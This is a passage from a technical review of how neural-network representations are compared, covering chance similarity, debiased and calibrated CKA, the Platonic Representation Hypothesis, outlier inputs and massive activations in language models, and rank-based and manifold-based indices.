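where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals p if all p components have the same variance, and 1 if a single component has all of it. The representation of 16 images in the previous section had four directions with singular values of 10, 3, 3 and 3, and its effective dimension is only 1.6.

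For normally distributed activations, the chance formula still holds with γ in place of p.

| Effective dimension of both layers | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

About 20 inputs per effective dimension keep the CKA that arises by chance below 0.05, and about 100 keep it below 0.01. Quemy found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of the smallest GPT-2, so that layer's effective dimension can't be above 2.5. Two unrelated layers like that would score under 0.003 with 1,000 inputs.

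The baseline still matters, because effective dimension varies a lot between models and between layers of one model. On the same inputs, chance raises CKA scores more for a model that spreads its variance more evenly. A low effective dimension also makes the score depend on very few directions, which a handful of outlying inputs may determine. Correlated units don't reduce chance similarity in CCA, because whitening makes every direction equally strong.

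### Random and shuffled controls

The most direct way to find the baseline is to destroy the relation between two representations and compute the score again. Murphy and colleagues did this when comparing brain recordings from people looking at photographs with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. They used 720 images for functional MRI and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The MRI data had about 1,000 measurement points per person in the primary visual cortex, so there were more columns (measurement points) than rows (images).

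One control replaced the brain data with a random matrix of the same shape. The other shuffled the rows of the real brain data, so that each response was paired with the wrong image. Standard CKA gave high scores to the random matrices. For the MRI data, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for MEG the two scores were equal. Without the shuffled control, both classifiers would have appeared to match the MEG data.

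Murphy and colleagues got different scores for random and shuffled data, which they take as a sign that standard CKA responds to some general structure in brain recordings. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of data differ in effective dimension. Shuffling the rows preserves the correlations between columns, so the effective dimension stays low, whereas independent random numbers spread the variance over every column. Murphy and colleagues also tried random data with the mean and spread of each real column, and got the same scores as with plain random data. This is to be expected, because matching the columns one at a time doesn't restore the correlations between them.

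Shuffled data is therefore the better control for a real comparison. The average shuffled CKA can be calculated without shuffling and is exactly √(γ₁γ₂)/(n − 1), where γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the two centred Gram matrices computed from the inputs used.

### The debiased estimator

The bias of standard CKA comes mainly from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, so the remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Kornblith and colleagues added such a version to an update of their CKA paper, using an estimator of HSIC that statisticians had already worked out. To compute it:

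1. Calculate the Gram matrix of each representation and set its diagonal to 0.
2. Centre the remaining entries. From each one, subtract its row's sum divided by n − 2 and its column's sum divided by n − 2, then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Keep the diagonal at 0.
3. Take the cosine between the two resulting matrices, as in standard CKA.

Debiased CKA adjusts each layer's similarity matrix so that every row sums to zero. As a result, the average score over all possible shuffles of one layer's inputs is exactly 0. Individual shuffles can score above or below 0, so the index ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. For unrelated, normally distributed data, the standard deviation is about 1.4/n regardless of layer width, or 0.0014 with 1,000 inputs.

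In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, debiased CKA was close to 0 for both controls. It was positive for the correctly paired MRI data, and it recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early layers and later areas resemble later layers. But the scores were small, and debiased CKA showed no similarity to the MEG data. When the researchers shuffled a growing share of the images, the score for the primary visual cortex fell steadily. Shuffling made no difference in a later area where debiased CKA had shown no similarity.

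A score labelled "CKA" may come from either estimator or from a third. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) notes that the bias of the usual HSIC estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the bias of one proposed in 2022 shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The choice hardly matters with thousands of inputs and a low effective dimension, but with a few hundred inputs, readers can't interpret a paper's scores unless it names its estimator.

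Debiasing doesn't change how CKA weights the directions. In the 16-image example, standard CKA gave 0.991 when three of the four properties faded and 0.988 when they vanished. Debiased CKA gave 0.992 and 0.990.

Debiased CKA and a shuffled control work well together. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked a language model to imagine the scene described in a caption, and compared its activations with those of a vision model that saw the corresponding image. With 1,024 caption–image pairs, debiased CKA was 0.410 when they averaged the activations over the generated text and 0.184 when they averaged over the prompt. To test whether averaging raised the score simply by removing noise, they added random noise to the averaged activations. This lowered the score for correct pairs but did not lower it for shuffled pairs, so noise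 reduction alone doesn't explain the result.

### When the units are also a sample

Debiased CKA corrects for having too few inputs. Neuroscientists also have too few units, because their electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Chun and colleagues show that this lowers the score. If q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of units sampled from two populations with effective dimensions γ₁ and γ₂, then on average

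debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)),

where the true CKA is the value for all the units and all possible inputs. Take two separate samples of 200 units from the same population, with an effective dimension of 300. The true CKA is 1, but the expected score is 0.40, and adding inputs doesn't raise it.

The cause is much the same as before. The denominator of CKA compares each representation with itself, so it includes terms that pair each unit with itself, and these terms make it too large. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that leaves out these terms as well. It is still slightly biased, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, but the remaining error was much smaller in their tests.

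Researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial layer, so they don't need this correction if they only want to compare two particular layers. They do need it if they keep a random subset of the units to save memory. It also matters when they treat their networks as samples from a wider population, for example to estimate how similar two architectures would be at unlimited width.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that when units are sampled, neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. Their proof uses two populations. Every unit in the first has the same response pattern. Each unit in the second has that pattern with probability r, and otherwise has an unrelated one. The true CKA is then r/√(2r² − 2r + 1), and the true squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√r. The only information about r in a sample is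 the number of units from the second population that have the first population's pattern, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in r. Neither formula is a polynomial, so no estimator can be right on average for every r.

Xiong and colleagues analyse a related measure that avoids the problem, the centered kernel distance (CKD). Its square is

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩,

where K and L are the centred Gram matrices, each divided by its number of units, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of their entries. There is no ratio or square root in this formula, so one can correct each term separately and the sum stays unbiased. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/n + 1/q₁ + 1/q₂. The number of dimensions in which the inputs vary doesn't appear in this rate, so natural images are not inherently harder than simple patterns.

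The bound also shows that adding inputs alone eventually helps little. With 100 inputs and 100 units from each system, ε is 0.03. Increasing the inputs to 10,000 lowers ε only to 0.02, while using 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units from each system lowers it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend sampling about as many inputs as units.

The drawback of CKD is that, unlike CKA, it depends on scale. If one network's activations are twice as large as another's, the distance is positive even when their geometry is identical. When Xiong and colleagues ranked the pairwise similarities among four networks and six recordings from monkey visual cortex, CKD recovered the correct ranking from small samples more reliably than CKA did, though they don't present CKD as a better index in general.

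### Calibrating any index by permutation

A debiased estimator has to fit one particular index, and none exists for nearest-neighbour overlap. Shuffling works for all of them. Gröger and colleagues turn it into a procedure that gives a corrected score and a p-value. With their settings of 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
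2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st, counting from the lowest, as the threshold τ.
4. If the real score is above τ, the calibrated score is (score − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is 0.
5. For the p-value, count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 201.

The calibrated score is 0 when chance could easily produce the raw similarity, and it stays at 1 for a perfect match. For 4,096 independent units, a raw CKA of 0.85 falls to about 0.25 with 1,000 inputs and to about 0.79 with 10,000.

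Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration procedure on random matrices with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. Raw scores rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at 0. The procedure wrongly classified unrelated data as similar no more than 5% of the time. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the debiased formula.

The number of layers inflates scores too. Many papers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance. Larger models tend to be both deeper and wider, and each of these raises their scores.

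Calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best doesn't fix this, because some of the 2,304 pairs will pass a 5% threshold by luck. Gröger and colleagues instead repeat the whole search on shuffled data. For each of 200 shuffles, they put the inputs in the same new order for every layer of the second model, recompute all the pairs and keep the highest score. They then use these 200 maxima to set the threshold for the maximum from the unshuffled data. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the 2,304 pairs amount to far fewer independent chances of a high score, and using the same order for every layer preserves this dependence. In a test with random layers, the raw maximum was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2, while the corrected maximum stayed about the same.

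The procedure assumes that under the null hypothesis any input could swap places with any other. Tokens from the same document or frames from the same video break this assumption, so the shuffling has to preserve those groups. Xiong and colleagues also object that a better zero point doesn't correct the rest of the scale. For example, if sampling too few units has halved a score, shuffling won't reveal it.

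A significant result also rules out only the null hypothesis that the two representations are unrelated. Almost any two networks that process the same images will pass this test, so that null hypothesis is plainly the wrong one for comparing two versions of one model.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

These corrections matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the representations of more capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The main evidence comes from comparing vision models' representations of images with language models' representations of the matching captions. The representations of more capable language models were more similar to those of the vision models.

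More capable language models are also wider and deeper, so chance similarity could produce the same trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia. They tested 204 model pairs, drawn from three families of language models and five of vision models, and took the best pair of layers for each, as the original study had. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. If the variance were spread evenly over all units, chance CKA would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 over that range. Real activations inflate CKA less, but the inflation still grows in the direction of the claimed effect.

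For each index, they then measured how closely similarity followed the capability of the language model, before and after calibration.

| Index | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The correlation of 0.45 is above zero, but the 204 pairs reuse the same models, so they carry less information than 204 independent pairs would. Calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with model size. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the geometry as a whole, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two representations with the same geometry necessarily have the same neighbours. RBF CKA with a narrow kernel,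 which depends on the distances between nearby inputs, showed no similarity after calibration, so the models seem to share neighbours but not the distances between them.

Researchers dispute whether the agreement is only local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways, because it covers only close pairs of inputs instead of all pairs and ignores the numerical values that CKA compares. To separate the two differences, the paper introduces an index that ignores the values but spans the whole dataset. The index counts how many links two representations share in their minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the smallest total length. After the same calibration, this overlap also rose with capability.

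You et al. then also required the shared links to have similar lengths. The stricter this requirement, the weaker the trend became, for both neighbours and the spanning tree. They conclude that models converge at every scale on which inputs are related, but much less on the distances between them.

Both parts of this evidence have a weakness. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the rise in tree overlap may therefore repeat the neighbour result. The length requirements are also severe. At the middle setting, a link whose length differs by 1% between the two models loses 63% of its weight, and at the strictest setting a difference of 0.01% has the same effect. Separately trained networks could hardly pass such a test even if their geometry were converging.

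The Platonic hypothesis is therefore better supported as a claim about neighbours than about overall geometry. After calibration, the evidence that overall geometry grows more similar is weak.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Shuffling and debiasing remove the similarity that unrelated data would show, but two networks that see the same images are always related, even if neither has learned anything. Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so both networks' Gram matrices resemble the Gram matrix of the images, and therefore each other.

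Cui, Kumar and colleagues (*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, 2022) made two scrambled copies of a trained ResNet-18 by adding large random noise to all of its weights. On the first layer, the two scrambled copies had a CKA of 0.99 with each other, while the original network and a version fine-tuned on a similar task had a CKA of only 0.95.

Their correction estimates how much of each network's Gram matrix the inputs can explain, and removes it. If K₀ is the Gram matrix of the raw inputs and K is that of a layer, they find the α that makes K − αK₀ smallest, discard any negative eigenvalues of this difference, and compute CKA from the result. In the example, this lowers the scrambled pair's score to 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair's to 0.72, which is the expected order.

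The example used only 20 images, so chance similarity may have contributed to the 0.99. A larger test by Cui and colleagues, using the CIFAR-10 test images, is more convincing. They compared an ImageNet-trained network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and checked how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the blocks of the network, 24% of the trained pairs did so with standard CKA and 50% with the corrected version. In the third and fourth blocks, all of the trained pairs scored clearly higher with the corrected version and none did with standard CKA. In deeper blocks, none did with either index, possibly because the two datasets contain different classes.

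Regressing out the inputs' similarities may also remove structure that a trained network preserves because the task requires it. The correction also assumes that the inputs' similarities add to those the network creates. An easier safeguard is to score a pair of untrained networks on the same inputs and report the result next to the main one. If the untrained pair scores 0.9, a score of 0.92 for the trained pair isn't evidence that the trained networks learned the same thing.

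### Symmetries in the inputs

The choice of inputs can also make equivalent representations look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies inputs with a symmetry, such as directions on a circle, where no direction is special. In its simplest model, four units have preferred directions 90° apart, and each responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or not at all if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle gives an equally good code, from which a linear readout can still recover the input exactly.

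The two codes can nevertheless have different Gram matrices. Suppose the units of one network prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and those of the other prefer 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. If the test inputs are also at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each input activates one unit in the first network and two in the second. Neighbouring inputs share no active units in the first network but share one in the second, so CKA is 0.82. Shifting the four test inputs by 22.5° makes the Gram matrices identical and raises CKA to 1, although neither network has changed.

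Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth find the same effect in networks trained on images, where the symmetry is less obvious. They also show that noise in ordinary gradient descent can make such a code drift during training, so its Gram matrix keeps changing while the code remains just as useful. Falling similarity between checkpoints could therefore reflect drift among equivalent solutions. This holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry, so rotating the code may matter if a task treats upright images differently from tilted ones.

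### How stable scores are across datasets

Even without symmetries, a score on one dataset may not carry over to another. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. For every two datasets, they correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. The correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so scores on one dataset account for a little over half the variation between model pairs on another.

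Scores in the middle of the range varied more than very high or very low ones. The training objective affected consistency more than architecture or size did. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, had the most consistent similarities to each other and to other models. Comparisons between label-trained models and models trained on image–text pairs were the least consistent. Medical images and close-ups of aircraft gave results that agreed poorly with those from almost every other dataset, so a ranking based on everyday photographs may not hold for them.

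Ciernik and colleagues also found that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet, which has over a million. Beyond that, adding more images of the same kind improves the estimate very little, and it is more useful to compute the score on a second, different set of inputs.

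## How a few inputs can decide the score

Even 10,000 varied images can give a misleading CKA if a few of them produce much larger activations than the rest. CKA's numerator includes a term for each input paired with itself, equal to the product of the input's squared distances from the average activation in the two networks. Doubling both distances multiplies this term by 16, and an input ten times as far from the average as the others in both networks has a term 10,000 times as large as theirs.

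### What happens when some inputs move away

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compare a centred representation X with a copy in which some inputs have moved. A fraction ρ of the inputs stay where they are, and the rest shift by a distance c in one direction v. As c grows without limit,

CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / √Σλᵢ²,

where m is the mean activation of the unshifted inputs in X, and λᵢ is the variance along X's i-th principal component.

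After centring, the copy is Y = X + c·avᵀ, where the vector a has entry ρ for each shifted input and ρ − 1 for each unshifted one.

1. When c is large, the second term swamps the first, and Y's Gram matrix approaches c²aaᵀ. This matrix records only which inputs moved.
2. CKA is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, which now equals ‖Xᵀa‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖a‖²). The distance c has cancelled.
3. Because X is centred, the shifted inputs' activations add up to minus the sum of the unshifted ones, so Xᵀa = −nρm. Also, ‖a‖² = nρ(1 − ρ) and ‖XXᵀ‖ = n√Σλᵢ². Substituting these gives the formula.

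The limit therefore depends on how far apart the two groups already were in X, and not on the direction of the shift. If their means coincide, m is 0 and CKA falls to 0.

### One outlier among 10,000 inputs

Moving a single input is the case ρ = 1/n because, after centring, moving one input away from the others is the same as moving all the others away from it. Suppose X has 10,000 inputs and 100 directions, each with variance 1. A typical input then has a norm (distance from the average) of 10. As one such input moves farther and farther away, CKA tends to 1/9,999 × 100/10, or about 0.001.

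The table shows the intermediate stages of a move at right angles to the input's original activations. The last column gives s, the overlap used to compute Procrustes distance.

| Distance moved, in typical norms | Outlier's share of the copy's variance | CKA with the original | Procrustes overlap s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 32 | 9% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.71 |
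| 1,000 | 99% | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The other 9,999 inputs are identical in every row. Procrustes also fails, but only after a larger move, because it gives strong directions less weight than CKA does. Mean CCA stays above 0.99 throughout because the move alters only one of the copy's 100 directions. Debiased CKA does somewhat better than standard CKA, giving 0.58 at 100 norms, because it leaves out the diagonal, which contains the outlier's largest entry.

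CKA starts to collapse when the outlier's distance reaches about √n/γ^¼ times the typical norm, where n is the number of inputs and γ is the effective dimension. That is about 32 times the typical norm in this example, and about 10 times with 1,000 inputs.

It would be unusual for one photograph to be 100 times as far out as a typical one. Davari and colleagues moved the representations of single images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and they also had to move them fairly far to get a low CKA. Moving a whole group of images lowers CKA at a much smaller distance.

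### Moves that a classifier ignores

A linear classifier decides between two classes by comparing ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of its weights w and the activations x, with a threshold. If v is perpendicular to w, then ⟨w, x + cv⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩ for any c. One class can therefore move any distance along v while the same boundary separates the classes with the same margins, but the theorem still applies, so CKA falls.

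Davari and colleagues used artificial data to show the effect of moving a group of points. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a second cube, whose centre was 1.1 away along the first axis. As they moved the second cube in a random direction, linear CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2. According to the theorem, it should pass 0.2 when the cube has moved by about 11 and level off at about 0.11. A move of 11 is not large, since two random points in the same cube are typically 13 apart.

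RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when the kernel's bandwidth, σ, was the median distance between points or half of it. With σ at 0.2 times the median, the score didn't change, but probably for a trivial reason. In 1,000 dimensions nearly all pairs of points are about equally far apart, so this narrow kernel gives two different points a similarity of roughly four in a million. Each point is then similar only to itself, and any two tables of such similarities match. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) reports a similar experiment with two clusters, in which a smaller bandwidth did not prevent the fall.

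For a more realistic test, Davari and colleagues took the activations of 10,000 training images in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They fitted linear boundaries that separated the ten classes with about 91% accuracy, then moved the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations quickly dropped to about 0, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both.

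Whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is for. Moving a class far from the others does change the geometry, and a researcher studying geometry may want to know about it. But the score doesn't show what stayed the same. In the cube experiment, CKA is near 0.1 even though all the distances within each cube are unchanged. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such moves may not occur in many applications, but when they trained a network to have higher CKA between its layers, part of one class moved away from the rest.

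### When both networks have the same outlier

An input that is an outlier in both representations raises CKA, even if the representations are otherwise unrelated, while an outlier in only one lowers it. CKA can be written as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each network. If the first component has nearly all the variance in both networks, the other terms are negligible and CKA is approximately ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², where u₁ and v₁ are the first components' patterns of values across the inputs. With one extreme input, each pattern has a large value for that input and nearly equal small values for the others. The two patterns are therefore nearly the same whichever units produce them, and CKA approaches 1.

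If two unrelated networks are compared on 10,000 inputs and each network's activations vary equally along 100 directions, their CKA is 0.01 by chance. If one input has an activation norm 10 times the typical norm in both networks, CKA is still only 0.02. It rises to 0.47 at 32 times the typical norm and 0.97 at 100 times.

Debiased CKA handles this case well when there is only one outlier. It leaves out the diagonal of each network's similarity matrix, which contains the outlier's similarity to itself, so the score returns to about 0. But if there are two outliers that point the same way within each network, their similarity to each other is off the diagonal and still counts, so debiased CKA is 0.98 at 100 norms.

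Two clusters that are far apart have the same effect. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) shuffle the points within one of the clusters, which destroys its internal arrangement. CKA between the original and shuffled versions still approaches 1 as the clusters move further apart.

### Block structure in wide and deep networks

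Shared outliers explain a pattern that at first seemed to be a discovery about large networks. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) computed CKA between all pairs of layers within image classifiers of different sizes. In wide or deep networks, a long run of consecutive layers had very similar representations, which appeared as a bright square on a heatmap that they called the block structure. It depended on network size relative to the amount of training data, and narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

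Removing some of the layers inside the block barely affected accuracy, which gave some support to the interpretation that these layers do little. But the high scores came almost entirely from the first principal component, which explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this component, the block nearly disappeared. The component differed between networks trained from different random starts, so layers looked almost identical within one network but very different across networks.

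In a second paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the component to a small group of images, which they call dominant datapoints. Most images had small values along this component, while a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one network the dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same architecture they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, but a plain white one did not.

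The most direct evidence comes from leaving these images out. Removing the most dominant 10% eliminated the block structure in all three training runs of a 164-layer network, without any change to the networks. In one run, removing 1% was enough.

Nguyen and colleagues used the debiased estimator in both papers, and the block structure still appeared. This fits the calculation above, because the dominant images form a group whose activations point in similar directions. In one batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant for a wide network and 2 for a deep one.

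Networks can perform well without the dominant component. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The block structure disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. For example, the accuracy of a 218-layer network rose from 74.1% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Networks trained with the penalty also had more similar representations across random starts.

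Dominant images also complicate comparisons between checkpoints. In a 110-layer network, the block was visible after the first pass through the training data, and the heatmap hardly changed after the twentieth. The images responsible for the block kept changing for much longer, and many checkpoints from the first half of training had low CKA with the final network. In a 164-layer network, CKA with the final model fell at certain points late in training, just when one of the dominant images stopped producing large activations. A sudden fall in CKA between two checkpoints may therefore mean only that different images have become dominant.

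### Very large activations in language models

Extreme outliers are common among the tokens of language models. *Massive activations* are very large values that a few units take on a few tokens. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They occur in the same few units, persist from the shallow layers through the middle ones, and shrink in the last layers.

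Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, measured the norm of the first token in six models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. It rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers. They also proved that the largest squared singular value of the activation matrix is at least the squared norm of this token. In a text of 512 tokens, a first token with 1,000 times the norm of the others accounts for 99.95% of the matrix's sum of squares, so nearly all of that sum lies along one direction. When they blocked the step that creates this large norm in Llama 3 8B, the first token's norm stayed within twice that of other tokens and the activations remained spread over more directions.

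These distances are much larger than the 32 norms at which CKA broke down in the example. If the first token is among the inputs, two middle layers that both have a massive activation there should score close to 1, however the models process the rest of the text. Comparing a layer before the massive activation appears with a layer after it appears should give a score close to 0. In Pythia-410M the change always occurs at layer 5, so a heatmap of this model could show a sharp boundary there that has little to do with how the model processes most words. Debiasing won't help if the sample contains many texts, because each text adds another first token with a similar activation.

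Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *LastOPD* while training a small model to imitate a larger one. They compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B, two open-weight models from Alibaba, on tokens from 200 texts. Before that training began, CKA between middle layers was 0.99, although the models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Nearly all pairs of middle layers scored similarly high, so CKA did little to help match them. Layer 6 of the large model was the best match for every one of the small model's layers 1 to 15.

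Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of units with the largest average activations (20 from the small model and 25 from the large one). The best matches moved closer to the expected order, and the CKA between the last layers was only 0.38. The two models may still have a lot in common, but the original score of 0.99 was poor evidence of that.

This effect varies with the model and with how tokens are sampled. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in models with such large values, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. The same study found no value above about 40 in Llama 3 8B, which seems to conflict with the huge first-token norms that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in that model. The results possibly differ because Llama puts a special marker before the text, which a study of the words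 alone would leave out.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that changing a model's normalisation can suppress massive activations, while *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when models were given a separate channel for their answer, the same kind of outlier formed inside it. A low CKA between two architectures could therefore mean only that one has massive activations and the other doesn't. Two versions of one model usually have the same massive activations, so any error is more likely to make them look too similar.

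### How to check for dominant inputs

The simplest check is to list the norms of the centred rows in both representations. If the largest norm is more than a few times the median, each input's contribution to the score is worth computing. CKA's numerator is a sum over pairs of inputs, so an input's contribution can be measured by adding up the terms that involve it and dividing by the total. Another quick check is the share of variance in the first principal component, although a high share can also come from a difference that runs through the whole dataset.

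The next step is to recompute CKA without the inputs that have the largest norms in either network, removing the same ones from both. Researchers should try several cut-offs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, because Nguyen and colleagues needed different ones for different training runs. If the score hardly changes, outliers are not driving it. If it changes a lot, researchers should report both scores. This check takes very little compute, but the new score no longer covers the removed inputs, which may be the ones on which the networks differ. For language models, dropping the first token of every text is a sensible start, but it does not remove the massive activations on punctuation.

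### Removing units and normalising

Many researchers remove units instead of inputs. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares language models' activations on clean and altered text, drops the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. Removing units keeps every token in the comparison, but the number five is arbitrary, and the result depends on which units carry the outlier. If a rotation had spread the same outlier over all the units, dropping five would barely reduce its effect, so the procedure loses CKA's invariance to rotation. Removing the first principal component keeps that invariance but discards any real information in that component.

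Another option is to divide each input's activations by their length, so that only direction counts. This stops a single input from dominating through its size, but it also ignores real differences in magnitude. It does not help much against a group of outliers that point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues found that a cosine kernel, which normalises in this way, still separated dominant images from the rest. The blocks of similar layers were weaker than with linear CKA, but they disappeared only when the dominant images were removed.

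Normalising each vector also fails when one unit is large in all of them. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in different languages within Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 4B and 12B versions, a single very large unit made the cosine similarity between directions much higher, even though cosine similarity ignores vector length. The researchers set that unit to zero before comparing the directions.

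### Rank-based indices

Rank-based indices limit the influence of outliers by design. The Triplet Similarity Index (TSI), which Soares and colleagues propose, checks whether one input is closer to a second or to a third. The score is the fraction of triplets for which the result is the same in both networks. The related Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) compares the distance between one pair of inputs with the distance between another pair. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 on both indices, regardless of the number of inputs or units.

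In TSI and QSI, an outlier can affect only the triplets or quadruplets that include it, however far away it is. If 20 of 1,000 inputs move, 94% of triplets and 92% of quadruplets contain none of them, so if both indices started at 1, TSI can't fall below 0.94 and QSI can't fall below 0.92. Soares and colleagues tested this by moving 2% of the inputs in random directions, using artificial data and the activations of an image classifier. TSI and QSI stayed high, while CKA fell almost to zero. SVCCA and PWCCA fell less than CKA.

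Nearest-neighbour overlap also fell almost to zero, even though the index doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are. This happened because Soares and colleagues defined nearest neighbours by inner product. An input with huge activations has a large inner product with about half of the others, so it enters their neighbour lists. With ordinary distances, the overlap should have stayed at about 0.96, because the moved inputs would only have dropped out of the lists. Papers that report neighbour overlap should therefore state how they define a neighbour.

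Computing TSI exactly takes time proportional to n² log n, but a random sample of about 18,400 triplets estimates it with an error below 0.01 with 95% probability, however large the dataset. TSI's main weakness is that ranks discard magnitudes. In an example from Soares and colleagues with two widely separated pairs of points, halving the gap within one pair leaves TSI at 1 but lowers QSI to 1/3. Scores can also be hard to tell apart. When they compared images with their text labels in CLIP, a model trained to match the two, a typical TSI was 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

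### Local indices and manifold-based alignment

Islam and colleagues keep the form of CKA but change the table of similarities. Their manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) gives each input a nonzero similarity only to its k nearest neighbours. The similarity falls with distance, at a rate set separately for each input so that every row of the table has the same total, which means a distant input has no more weight than any other. The name comes from the idea that the activations lie on a curved surface, or manifold, which the links between neighbours approximate.

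When Islam and colleagues moved one of two clusters away from the other, MKA settled at a fairly high value while CKA kept falling. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the block structure that CKA showed was much weaker with MKA and disappeared in the later layers. Restricting RBF CKA to nearest neighbours gave results between those of CKA and MKA.

However, local indices can miss large changes in the overall arrangement. Soares and colleagues construct three tight clusters and move one of them to a completely different place. Every input keeps its neighbours, so neighbour overlap stays at 1. MKA uses only distances to the k nearest neighbours, so it would also miss the move if k is smaller than the number of inputs in each cluster.

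On ReSi, a benchmark of six tests for similarity indices, MKA had the best average rank for image models, but ordinary RBF CKA was clearly better for the two language models, BERT and ALBERT. For graph networks, MKA did about as well as other local indices.

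## Whether the scores track what networks do

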